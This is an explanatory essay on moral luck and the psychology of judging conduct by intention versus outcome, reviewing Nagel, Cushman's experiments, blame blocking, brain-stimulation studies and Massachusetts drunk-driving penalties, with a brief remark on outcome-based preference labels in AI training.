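# Judging conduct by intention or by outcome: moral luck, omission bias and the labels used to train AI

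## Two drunk drivers and the problem of moral luck

People judge one another's conduct by its intention and its outcome. The two usually agree, since people who mean harm are more likely to cause it than people who take care. They differ when a would-be killer misses, or when a small lapse of attention kills someone. Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck, which occurs when people correctly judge someone morally for something that depended on factors outside that person's control. They disagree about whether moral luck ever occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like an oxymoron, and the argument over whether results should affect punishment goes back at least to Plato. Psychologists came to the subject later, and measure how much results change people's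 judgments. They also study omission bias, the related tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by failing to act.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), a paper on the psychology of moral judgment, introduces the problem with two drunk drivers. Hal and Peter drink beer at a bar on a snowy day, drive away drunk, and lose control of their cars on the slick roads. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Cushman writes, Hal can expect a $250 fine, while Peter faces at least two and a half years in prison and perhaps fifteen. The two men seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it seems wrong to fine Peter only $250 for killing a girl, and just as wrong to imprison Hal for years for hitting a tree.

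### The penalties in 2008 and now

Cushman gave those figures as the law of 2008. As of 2026, *Mass. General Laws c.90 § 24* punishes a first offence like Hal's with a fine of $500 to $5,000, up to two and a half years' imprisonment, or both. It also adds a separate $250 assessment to the fine. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 24D* sets a $250 fee for first offenders who enter an alcohol education programme. Cushman's number may come from one of these charges.

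Peter's range of two and a half to fifteen years is the state prison term for homicide by motor vehicle while under the influence, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 24G*. Judges can instead impose one to two and a half years in a jail or house of correction. Justia's *Section 24G Homicide by motor vehicle; punishment* (2010) already includes this alternative, so two and a half years was probably not the true minimum in 2008 either. Prosecutors can also charge manslaughter committed while driving drunk, an offense created by a 2005 law that carries 5 to 20 years under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 131/2*. Insurance Journal's *Man Found Guilty of Manslaugher Under New Mass. Drunk Driving Statute* (2007) reported the first guilty verdict at a trial under that law. The driver was sentenced to five years for a crash that killed a 16-year-old girl in another car.

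| Driver | Possible charge | Penalty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | Driving under the influence, first offence | Fine of $500 to $5,000, up to 2½ years' imprisonment, or both |
| Peter | Homicide by motor vehicle | 30 days to 2½ years in jail, a fine of $300 to $3,000, or both |
| Peter | Homicide by motor vehicle while under the influence | 2½ to 15 years in state prison or 1 to 2½ years in jail, plus a fine of up to $5,000 |
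| Peter | Manslaughter while driving drunk | 5 to 20 years in state prison, plus a fine of up to $25,000 |

The sentencing ranges therefore overlap on paper, and Hal could serve longer than Peter if Hal's judge were severe and Peter's lenient. The girl's death raises the maximum sentence from two and a half years to fifteen or twenty. Section 24D also lets a court put a first offender like Hal on probation, with the education programme and a licence suspension that for most adults lasts 45 to 90 days. Drivers who caused a death or serious injury in the same events don't qualify for this option, however similar their driving.

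### Three claims that cannot all be true

The trouble with Hal and Peter comes from three claims, each of which most people would accept if they met it alone:

1. Nobody should judge two people differently because of factors outside those people's control. This is the control principle.
2. Peter deserves a worse judgment than Hal.
3. Only factors outside their control separate Hal from Peter.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If the men differ only in luck, and luck cannot affect what people deserve, then Peter cannot deserve worse. If he does deserve worse and they differ only in luck, then luck can affect what people deserve, and the control principle is false.

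There are good reasons to accept the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it from a broader one, that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control, and supports it with simple examples. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you no longer want to blame her. Or suppose two careful drivers obey every rule of the road, and one of them kills a dog that runs out in front of the car. Few of us would blame that driver more than the other.

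In *Moral Luck*, an essay that began as a reply to Williams, Nagel (1979) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. Nagel thinks it would be too easy to treat the control principle as a rough generalisation and drop it once counterexamples turn up, because we still find it persuasive in cases beyond those that first suggested it. For example, Peter had no control over where the girl was playing, and that seems to matter in itself, whatever theory one holds.

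But the second claim is also persuasive. Nagel describes a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the sidewalk. If the sidewalk is empty, he will blame himself, and others will blame him, far less than if he had killed someone, although he was just as reckless. Nagel argues that people can state the verdict for each outcome in advance, so shock does not explain the difference. In his example, someone who launches a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime already knows that he will be justified if it succeeds and responsible for suffering in vain if it fails. Adam Smith noticed the same tension in the eighteenth century. He wrote that everyone agrees in the abstract that only the intention should count, but hardly anyone's feelings follow that rule in particular cases.

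The third claim holds because Cushman designed the case to make it true. In real life, the collision might be a sign that Peter was drunker or driving faster, and some philosophers think we judge him more harshly because we make such guesses. Others reject the control principle and accept moral luck. Both groups have to explain why the claim they reject seemed so plausible.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

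Results are only one place where luck gets in. Nagel lists four, for which the usual names are resultant, circumstantial, constitutive and causal luck.

Resultant luck is luck in how an act turns out. If a gunman fires at his victim and a bird flies into the bullet's path, he is guilty of attempted murder instead of murder. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A man who served as a concentration camp officer could have lived without hurting anyone if the Nazis had never taken over Germany. Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and inclinations. Nagel's example is an envious person who congratulates rivals cordially and does nothing to spoil their success, but whom people still condemn for the envy. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that made a person choose as he did. A man may have become the sort of person who commits murder as the inevitable result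 of past circumstances he did not control. Causal luck is the old problem of free will, and some philosophers think it adds nothing to circumstantial and constitutive luck taken together.

Applying the control principle to all four kinds of luck means discounting an agent's results, circumstances and temperament, and the causes of the agent's choices. The part of the agent left to judge then shrinks to what Nagel calls an "extensionless point". Nagel offers no solution and suspects that there is none.

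Hal and Peter differ only in resultant luck, as do most of the pairs that psychologists and criminal lawyers compare. This makes the question narrower and easier to handle, because someone can doubt that the girl's position in the road should count against Peter without holding any view on free will.

### Wrongness, blame, punishment, character

"Peter deserves worse" leaves open what he deserves worse of. Everyday speech runs together at least four questions about the drive home.

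A judgment of wrongness is about the act. Hal and Peter did the same thing in the same state, and Cushman assumes most readers will call the two drives equally wrong. A judgment of blame is about how much blame the person deserves, and here people's intuitions are less firm. Punishment concerns what others may do to the person, and the authorities may have reasons for treating the two men differently, such as deterrence, that have little to do with how blameworthy each man is. A judgment of character is about what sort of person the act shows him to be. A man who drives home drunk shows the same carelessness about other people's lives whether or not anyone is in the road.

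Two groups of psychologists seem to have misunderstood each other because they didn't make these distinctions. Researchers in the tradition of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, tended to ask whether someone had behaved badly or naughtily, and they concluded that adults judge mainly by intention. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain events and assign responsibility for them, asked about blame and punishment. They concluded that adults look first for whoever caused the harm, and that they don't blame even a malicious person if no harm occurs. Cushman suspected that each group was right about the question it had asked, and ran experiments that support this.

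The distinctions also weaken the three-way conflict a little. It is a strict contradiction only if the control principle and the verdict on Peter concern the same kind of judgment. Someone can consistently hold that Hal and Peter are equally to blame but that Peter should serve longer, unless punishment must match blame. The philosophical literature concentrates on blame and responsibility, where the conflict is hardest to avoid.

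### What the driver had in mind

"Intention" also needs care, because it can refer to a belief, which in these cases is what the agent expects to happen, or to a desire, which is what the agent wants to happen. In Cushman's example, I do wrong if I serve a guest a cake that I believe is poisoned, even if I wish the guest no harm, but I do nothing wrong by serving it if I merely hope it is poisoned and don't believe at all that it is.

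On a standard philosophical definition, someone brings about an outcome intentionally when he desires and foresees it. A stricter definition also requires the outcome to come about by the means he planned. If a man driving to shoot his rival accidentally runs him over and kills him, he wanted and expected the death, but he did not kill intentionally in this stricter sense. Ordinary usage is looser, and people often say that someone caused a bad side effect intentionally even when he only foresaw it. They are less likely to say this about a good side effect.

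None of this quite describes Hal or Peter, who neither wanted nor expected to hit anybody. Lawyers have better words for them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, grades the states of mind behind a harmful result in four steps:

- A person acts purposely when causing the result is his conscious object.
- He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain.
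- He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- He acts negligently when he should be aware of such a risk and is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The difference between the two is whether the person was aware of the danger. Peter was reckless if he thought about the beer and the ice as he turned the key and drove anyway, and negligent if the danger never crossed his mind. The Massachusetts Legislature now defines recklessness in much the same words. A sober driver there who kills someone can get up to five years in state prison if he was reckless, but at most two and a half years in jail if he was negligent.

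An agent's mental history is what the agent believed, wanted and considered up to the moment of acting. Hal and Peter could have identical mental histories.

### Intent by outcome

Experimenters vary mental history and results separately to find out how much weight people give to each. The simplest design has four cells.

| | No harm results | Harm results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent neither expects nor wants harm | Harmless act | Accidental harm |
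| The agent means to do harm | Attempted harm | Intended harm |

The outcome effect is the difference in judgments between two cells in the same row, where the conduct is the same and only the result changes. Comparing two cells in the same column shows the effect of intent. Researchers define the rows slightly differently. The brain-imaging study *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind* varied whether the agent believed that the act would do harm. Cushman varied belief and desire independently, which doubles the four cells to eight.

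In two of the cells, harmless act and intended harm, intent and outcome match, so judging by either leads to much the same verdict. The other two, attempted harm and accidental harm, show which one people weigh more heavily. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* summarises earlier findings that people judge attempted harm as less permissible and more blameworthy than accidental harm, so intent usually counts for more. How much more varies between people. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, adolescents living in institutions judged accidental harm less permissible than a comparison group did.

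If one ignores the tree, Hal and Peter both belong in the top row of the grid, along with a sober driver doing twenty miles an hour with newly checked brakes. This is a weakness of the grid, because recklessness and negligence lie somewhere between its rows. When an experiment leaves them vague, readers may fill in the details themselves. Nagel suggests that, for negligence and attempts, culpability corresponds roughly to the fault in the agent's mind multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This works for the careful driver, whose fault is zero and who therefore bears no blame whatever happens. It works less well for a gunman who misses, because the harm is zero and so his culpability should be zero, yet nobody thinks he is innocent.

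The same grid applies to the training of AI systems. Developers give a system rewards, which are numbers that make the rewarded behaviour more likely. They often learn these rewards from preference labels, which record which of two answers or trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions) an evaluator prefers. An evaluator who labels conduct only by its results uses the columns of the grid and ignores the rows. Attempted harm then gets the same label as a harmless act, and a drunk drive home on an empty road gets the same label as a sober one.

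## The welding class: wrongness tracks belief, punishment also tracks harm

To test his suspicion about the two groups of psychologists, Cushman had to ask about wrongness, blame and punishment for the same acts, and to vary separately what the agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one of the stories that Cushman wrote, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld pieces of metal with a partner. Three parts of the story change:

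- Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, or she wants only to weld the metal.
- She thinks that heat will travel down the piece her partner is holding and burn the hand, or she thinks that the weld will cause no injury at all.
- The metal burns her partner's hand, or her partner happens to let go in time.

Each of the three parts has two options, which makes eight versions, some of them strange. In one, Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, doesn't expect the welding to do it, and welds anyway. Cushman needed such versions because belief and desire usually occur together, which makes it impossible to tell which one readers are responding to.

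He wrote 64 stories, eight versions for each of eight settings, including a carnival and a dentist's office. Volunteers read them on a website called the Moral Sense Test. Each volunteer read eight stories, one from each setting and one of each version, so nobody could compare lucky and unlucky versions of the same story. Each also answered only one kind of question, on a seven-point scale. In Experiment 1, 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. In Experiment 2, two more groups of 160 rated whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden and how much punishment the agent should get.

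### What the percentages measure

Cushman reports the results as shares of the variability in average ratings across the eight versions of the welding story. To measure this variability, one squares the difference between each version's average and the overall average, then adds up the squares. A factor's share is the percentage of that total it accounts for. If the four versions in which Jenny expects a burn all averaged 6 and the other four all averaged 2, belief would have a share of 100%, and desire and consequence would have none.

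For this calculation, Cushman treated each story's mean rating, from at least ten people, as a single observation. He wanted to know whether the pattern holds across stories about burned hands, broken ankles and poisonings, not just in one story. Averaging also removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so a share of 62% for belief doesn't mean that belief explains 62% of how any one reader answers. Cushman also compared the questions using individual answers and found the same differences between them.

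The shares are calculated from squares, so they also make gaps look larger than they are. If expecting harm raises a rating by three points and causing harm raises it by one, the shares are nine to one. The last column of the table corrects for this by taking square roots. It compares how far ratings move when belief and desire both change with how far they move when only the result changes.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence | Mental state compared with consequence |
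|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% | about 7 times |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% | about 7 times |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% | 2.3 times |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 times |

Interactions between the factors and random error make up the remaining 10 to 15% in each row.

The results for wrongness and permissibility are almost identical. Consequences account for only 3% of the variability in each, a small but statistically significant effect. Their share is about seven times as large for blame and punishment, which is the evidence that punishment tracks outcomes. But it does so only by comparison with wrongness, because belief and desire together still account for 68% of the variability in punishment, against 20% for consequences. These figures suggest that people would assign more punishment to someone who tries to burn a hand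 and fails than to someone who burns one by accident.

A later experiment with different stories produced much the same proportions. In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) had 72 students in Belgium assign zero to six punishment tokens before stimulation began. Attempted harm drew an average of 2.9 tokens and accidental harm 1.55. Intent changed the average by 2.7 tokens and outcome by 1.4.

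Intent affected blame about equally whether or not harm occurred, and interactions between the factors explained less than 0.1% of the variability in blame ratings. Cushman had not expected the factors to combine so simply. Attribution theory predicts that intent should matter a great deal when harm occurs and hardly at all when it doesn't. People blamed Jenny for a burn that never happened, and they blamed her slightly for a burn she had neither wanted nor foreseen. Blame and wrongness ratings differed most when Jenny meant to burn her partner but the partner let go, which lowered blame ratings more than wrongness ratings.

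Consequences count for nearly as much in judgments of punishment as in judgments of blame, so the result for blame probably doesn't come only from an ambiguity in the word. We blame the rain for a cancelled picnic without thinking that the rain did anything immoral, and some participants may have meant only that Jenny caused the burn. The question about punishment can't be read that way.

A more awkward problem is that readers don't always keep to the mental states a story gives them. Cushman concedes that they may have inferred desires from beliefs, or beliefs from desires. They may also infer mental states from results, which Kupfer et al. (2026), in the review *Mental states*, call "backwards inference". If so, part of the 20% for consequences reflects judgments about the agent's mind, and some researchers argue that outcomes affect judgments largely by making the agent seem negligent.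 The stories do little to settle this, because they leave out recklessness. Jenny either expects the burn or is sure there won't be one, while a drunk driver like Peter may think harm is possible without expecting it.

### A burn that Jenny did not cause

Cushman guessed that intent mattered so much when nobody was hurt because people who see no harm have nothing to trace back to a cause, and so rely on the agent's intent instead. Experiment 3 tests this by changing only the harmless versions. Jenny's partner still lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned by that. Jenny's beliefs, desires and actions are the same as before, and she still causes no harm, so the burn ought to make no difference to what she deserves.

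It made a large difference to blame and punishment. Ratings fell well below those in the first two experiments, and whether the agent had caused the harm came to matter far more than whether harm had occurred.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether the agent caused the harm | Consequence, in Experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 64% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 25% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
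| How much punishment? | 36% | 10% | 36% | 20% |

The agent's beliefs affected blame and punishment more when the agent had caused the burn than when something else had. Attribution theory predicts this interaction, which accounted for 5% of the variability in both judgments.

Cushman argues that the other source of harm did not simply distract people from Jenny, because distraction should also have changed judgments of wrongness, and those stayed the same. That last claim is a little too strong, because wrongness ratings were slightly but significantly lower in Experiment 3, even though belief, desire and causation kept roughly the same shares as before. Distraction may therefore have had a small effect, but that would not explain why blame fell so much further.

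### Poppy seeds and hazelnuts

Comparing ratings across experiments is risky, because "very much" punishment may mean something different when nobody in the stories gets hurt than when somebody always does. Each participant had also judged eight stories in a row. In Experiment 4, Cushman gave each person a single story and asked for a prison sentence, on a scale from none through six months and various numbers of years to life.

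Brown and Smith are runners, and Brown wants Smith out of the championship race. Brown is certain that poppy seeds would kill Smith, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad at a banquet. But Smith isn't allergic to poppy seeds. In one version he finishes the salad unharmed. In the other the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which Smith turns out to be fatally allergic, and he dies. (The paper's printed text says at one point that Brown has the hazelnut allergy. If participants saw the same slip, it may have confused a few of them.)

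The average severity of the sentences differed only slightly between the two versions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). But more people let Brown off entirely when Smith died of the hazelnuts. With 200 people reading each version, 34.5% gave no punishment when Smith died and 19.5% when he lived. Cushman repeated the experiment with 100 people per version and got 45% and 16%, respectively. Among those who gave any sentence, its length did not differ significantly between the versions.

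So a coincidental death made people about twice as likely to release a man who had tried to commit murder. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this, since Brown did the same thing for the same reason in both stories and did not cause the death.

### Two processes or one

Cushman calls this effect blame blocking and uses it to argue that people judge harmful acts through two processes that can compete. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and ask what the agent believed and wanted. When Smith dies, the first process leads people to the hazelnuts, and some stop there and clear Brown. When Smith lives, there is no harm to start from, so people use only the second process and condemn Brown. The all-or-nothing pattern fits this account, because people who stop at the hazelnuts give no sentence, while those who go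 on to consider Brown's plan find the same plan in both stories.

On a one-process account, people combine what they know about cause and intent before they reach any verdict. If they check causation first and consider intent only when the agent caused the harm, Brown should go free in both stories, because he caused no harm in either. If they punish attempts on intent alone, he should get the same sentence in both. Neither version predicts that an unrelated death will reduce his punishment.

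Cushman suggests that the process that starts from harm develops first in childhood and still influences adults' judgments of punishment. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) later interpreted children's judgments as support for the two-process model.

The argument depends on blame blocking more than is obvious, because the different shares for wrongness and punishment don't establish two competing processes. People could use a single process and give results more weight when asked about punishment. Cushman acknowledges that Experiment 4 used only one pair of stories, and that his claim of an all-or-nothing effect rests partly on a null result, the failure to find a difference in sentence length among those who punished Brown.

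### Later tests of blame blocking

In *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*, Prochownik and Cushman (2019) addressed the first weakness with 16 new pairs of stories, half about injuries and half about damaged property, and 1,280 American participants. People again gave attempted offenders less punishment when the harm happened by coincidence. The size of the effect varied from story to story, which Prochownik and Cushman could not explain.

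Prochownik and Cushman were mainly interested in a simpler explanation. People may take "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" to be about the attempt when Smith lives and about the death when he dies. If they are answering a question about the death, "none" is a sensible answer and there is no blocking to explain. Prochownik and Cushman told half of the participants to consider the "complete set of behaviors and facts", and the effect was no smaller. They also repeated the story of the runners with 840 people and got almost exactly the original result, with 35% giving no punishment when Smith died and 18% when he lived. Afterwards they asked the 420 people who had read about his death what they had taken the question to mean.

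| What people thought the prison time was for | Number of people | Gave no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkling the poppy seeds | 237 | 22% |
| Both the poppy seeds and the death | 102 | 43% |
| The death | 81 | roughly two-thirds |

Prochownik and Cushman leave out the last group, find that 28% of the others still gave no punishment, and conclude that misreading the question cannot explain the whole effect. But blame blocking would be most surprising in the first group, which is also the largest. There, 22% gave no punishment, which is not significantly different from the 18% among people who read that Smith lived. Most of the effect comes from people who thought they were punishing the death, at least in part. However, people explained their reading only after choosing a sentence, so someone who had just released a would-be murderer might well prefer to say that the question was about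 the death. The experiment can't show whether people chose the sentence because of their reading or reported the reading to justify the sentence.

The effect has also failed to appear where researchers expected it. In *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath (2021) predicted that advanced law students would resist it, because criminal law punishes attempts for what the offender was trying to do. They gave 1,008 students in Germany a version of the allergy story and a version of a story about an engineer who tries to electrocute a rival. In one version of the engineer story, the rival dies when the wind brings down a beam. Advanced law students showed no blame blocking, but neither did beginning law students or students of philosophy or natural science. Among 252 people who had never been to university, blame blocking appeared in the engineer story,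 where 18.9% gave no punishment after the coincidental death and 6.9% otherwise, but not in the allergy story. Across all 1,260 participants, the average sentence was about eight years with or without the death.

Prochownik and colleagues matched the two versions of each story more closely than earlier researchers had, and asked people to type in a number of years instead of picking from a list. Either change might have affected the result, and so might the country. Still, the effect is clear in American online samples but mostly absent in a large German one, which makes it a weak basis for a general theory of how people judge.

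### Evidence from the brain

If people run two assessments that can disagree, their brain activity might show signs of conflict when this happens. Accidental harm is such a case because the agent caused harm but meant none. Cushman cites a brain-imaging study he co-authored, *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which found signs of cognitive conflict for accidental harm but not for the other kinds of case. The study also examined the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that is active when people think about someone else's beliefs. This region was active in all four cells of the grid, and most active for attempted harm, where the agent's belief is the only ground for condemnation. People differ in how readily they forgive accidents, and Young and Saxe (2009) found in *Innocent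 intentions* that forgiveness for accidental harm correlates with neural activity.

Scans can show that a brain region is active during a judgment, but not whether it affects the verdict. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, therefore used magnetic pulses to interfere with that region. In the first experiment, participants judged stories after 25 minutes of stimulation. In the second, they received half-second bursts at the moment of judging. In one story, described by MIT News, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Participants judged attempts like this more permissible when the pulses targeted the right temporoparietal junction rather than a control site.

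The first experiment had only eight participants and the second only twelve, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. Young also told Live Science that participants judged accidents more harshly under stimulation. But Leloup and colleagues' comparison of the published results lists no significant effect on accidental harm in that study.

Other laboratories have since tried weak electric currents, with conflicting results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, dampened the right side while exciting the left. According to Leloup's comparison, people then judged attempted harm as more permissible, which matches the magnetic study. But they also judged harmless acts as more permissible, which is odd if the current only weakens the use of guilty beliefs. Another group excited the right side and found an effect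 only on judgments of accidental harm.

Leloup's two experiments gave conflicting results. In the first, which had 48 participants in three groups of 16, a weak current led people to blame accidental harm slightly more, though the effect fell just short of significance. In the second, which had 72 participants in groups of 24, a stronger current of the same kind led people to punish accidental harm less. Neither current changed judgments of attempted harm, where the magnetic study had found its main effect. Leloup and colleagues propose that the region helps people consider mitigating circumstances, such as a lack of intent to harm. They may be right, but the second experiment used a stronger current and also asked about punishment instead of blame, and either change could explain the conflicting results.

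There is less research on how the brain handles unintended harm. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, again including Cushman, 2017) reports that people process harmful outcomes partly with the brain network that responds to other people's pain, and that those in whom this network was more active judged more severely. This suggests that people blame others for accidental harm partly out of sympathy for the victim. The brain studies make it likely that people use different abilities to assess minds and harms, but one-process accounts allow for that too. Only the signs of conflict over accidental harm bear directly on whether two verdicts compete.

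### Separating the harm from its cause

In Jenny's story, a burned hand means both that somebody got hurt and that Jenny caused it. Experiment 1 varies both facts at once, while Experiment 3 varies only whether Jenny caused the harm. Cushman (2015) warned that the usual contrast between intent and outcome can cause confusion for a related reason. People seldom judge a state of mind or a result alone, because an action normally connects the two.

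In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (2024), Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues treat intent, outcome and causality as separate inputs to a judgment. In their model, all three can affect every kind of judgment, but intent should count for more in wrongness, and outcome and causality for more in blame. They tested the model on 144 psychology students in France, nearly all of them women, using a much larger set of stories than Cushman's. Each story ended with nobody hurt, someone hurt by the agent, or someone hurt by another cause. The students judged wrongness in some blocks of stories and blame in others. They rated each agent twice on a scale from 0 to 6, first knowing only the intent and again after learning how the story ended.

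Intent added about 2.5 points to the final ratings, causing the harm rather than leaving it to another source added 0.9, and the presence of harm added 0.8. The agent's state of mind again mattered much more than the results. The predicted contrast between wrongness and blame mostly did not appear. Outcome added 0.83 points to blame and 0.73 to wrongness, which was not a significant difference, and intent had practically the same effect on both. Only the effect of causality differed reliably, at 0.98 for blame and 0.82 for wrongness.

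The students answered by moving a mouse along the scale, and Gaboriaud and colleagues recorded each movement to see when each kind of information began to affect it. Intent, which the students already knew, affected the movement from the start. Outcome and causality had a steady effect only from about 60% of the way through. Causality's extra weight in judgments of blame appeared at about the same point and grew until the end.

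Their averages also count against blame blocking. Agents were rated 2.82 when another source caused the harm and 2.49 when nobody was hurt, so a coincidental injury made judgments harsher. Blame blocking predicts the opposite for blame, at least when the agent meant harm. The effects that Gaboriaud and colleagues report for intentional acts imply that a coincidental injury made judgments harsher in those cases too, by about a fifth of a point.

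This evidence alone does not justify giving up the distinction between wrongness and blame. Cushman gave each person one question, while the French students switched between two, and people who answer both may stop distinguishing them. The word "blame" is also ambiguous: Leloup and colleagues asked about punishment instead in their second experiment because some participants had read "blame" as punishment and others as wrongness. This may explain why blame judgments resemble wrongness judgments in some of these studies and punishment judgments in others. A large outcome effect is more likely to appear in judgments of punishment, which Gaboriaud and colleagues did not test here.

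### Whether praise works the same way

All these stories are about harm. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) tested whether people weigh intention as heavily when someone tries to help and fails, or helps by accident. They recruited participants online in China. One group of 623 read six stories of harm and rated how much blame the agent deserved, and another group of 628 read six stories of help and rated how much praise. Each story had four versions that followed the usual grid, with help in place of harm for the second group. In one of the helping stories, a woman warns a young skier about garbage on the slope. She believes either that he is a beginner who can't steer round it or that he is a professional in no danger, and her warning either saves him from a fall or turns out to be unnecessary.

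Li and colleagues also asked participants to rate the agent's intention and the outcome, and calculated how well each rating predicted blame or praise. A coefficient of 0.70 for intention means that blame rises by 0.70 standard deviations when the intention rating rises by one.

| Judgment | Intention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Praise | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The gap between the effects of intention and outcome was large for blame in every story. For praise it was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped in four of the six stories. Li and colleagues conclude that people put outcomes first when they praise. A safer conclusion is that intention loses its strong priority, and that people praise lucky help and well-meant failure to a similar degree. Li and colleagues suggest that people check what someone intended before blaming them because an undeserved accusation can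 hurt badly, whereas few people mind undeserved thanks.

Whether intention outweighs outcome in blame also seems to depend on who is judging. Li and colleagues gave two of the harm stories to 592 new participants, asking half to judge as outsiders and half to imagine being the victim, for example a neighbour who breathes in insecticide. Outsiders gave more weight to intention than to outcome (0.62 against 0.35), while imagined victims gave more weight to outcome (0.52 against 0.40). However, the two groups also answered differently worded questions. Outsiders said how much the woman with the insecticide should be blamed, while imagined victims said whether they would blame her. The answers could differ for the same person, since someone recovering from poisoning might well blame a neighbour while admitting that the neighbour didn't deserve it.

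## The toddler beside the bath: is the outcome effect a mistake?

How much an outcome affects people's judgment of conduct depends on who is judging and on whether they read one ending of a story or both. Kneer and Machery tested this in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) with a story about two mothers. Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will, and leaves him for five minutes. When she returns, he is dead, face down in the water. Beth does and believes the same things, but when she returns, her son is standing where she left him.

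The puzzle of moral luck depends on the assumption that someone who compares the two mothers will judge Anna more harshly. In most experiments, including Cushman's, participants are not asked to make this comparison. Kneer and Machery gave one story each to 196 people in the United States, and both stories to another 95, who always read about Anna first. Everyone rated how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was for doing so, whether it was permissible, and how much punishment she deserved.

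| Question | Outcome effect when each person saw one mother | Outcome effect when each person saw both | Share who judged both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects are given as Cohen's d, the gap between the average ratings of Anna and Beth divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

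So the outcome effect shrinks when people can compare the two mothers, and what remains of it for wrongness and blame comes from a small minority. For punishment, though, more than a third of those who saw both mothers still rated them differently. Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people whether Anna was "just as blameworthy as Beth", with matching questions for the other three judgments. For blame and wrongness 87% agreed, and for punishment 52%. On blame, 60% agreed completely, so those who agreed less strongly may have seen a slight difference.

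A second story gave much the same results. A toymaker switches to a paint supplier that used to have a problem with lead, believes the problem is over, and doesn't test the paint. In one ending three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is clean. Among people who read only one ending, the outcome effect was 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment. Of 320 people who read both, 83% found the two toymakers equally blameworthy but only 55% gave them equal punishment. Another 121 people read a description, with no story, of two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind but differ in luck. About three-quarters said the two were equally blameworthy, and just over half said they deserved equal punishment.

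In these results, blame judgments follow the same pattern as wrongness judgments, whereas in Cushman's they followed the same pattern as punishment judgments. The difference in wording may explain this. Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved, which can mean blame for the injury, and nobody deserves that if there was no injury. Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the mother was for leaving her son, which both mothers did. They add that other researchers' unpublished findings also show larger outcome effects for "blame" than for "blameworthy".

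### How a drowning could change the verdict

People who see only one mother do judge Anna more harshly, and there are at least three ways in which her son's death could bring this about:

- Directly. People judge Anna more harshly simply because the boy died.
- Through what people think she knew. Once they learn that he drowned, they suppose that Anna realised he might, and they condemn her for leaving anyway.
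- Through the apparent risk. Once they learn that he drowned, they think a drowning was likely all along. They conclude that Anna should have seen the danger, so they find her negligent, and they blame her for her negligence.

The last of these starts from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more probable or foreseeable after learning that it happened. On this explanation, people accept the story's description of what Anna believed, but fault her for not having a belief they think she should have had.

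Kneer and Machery asked 566 people to judge either how wrongly one of the mothers acted or how much punishment she deserved. Participants then rated what she knew, what she believed, what she should have believed, and how probable an accident was. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the mother knew an accident was highly probable averaged 3.38 for Anna and 3.14 for Beth, which is not a significant difference. This counts against the idea that the death changes what people think the mother knew. But participants put the probability of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have believed it was high (5.72 against 5.18).

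Kneer and Machery used mediation analysis to test whether these differences explain the verdicts. This method estimates how much of an effect would remain among people who gave the same rating on an intermediate question. If people who find Anna and Beth equally negligent also find them equally blameworthy, the outcome probably affects blame only through negligence.

This is roughly what happened in the toymaker story, where the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame once the analysis accounted for perceived probability and negligence. Perceived probability explained nearly all of the difference in negligence. In the story of Anna and Beth, negligence explained only part of the outcome's effect on wrongness. In both stories, the outcome also affected punishment directly.

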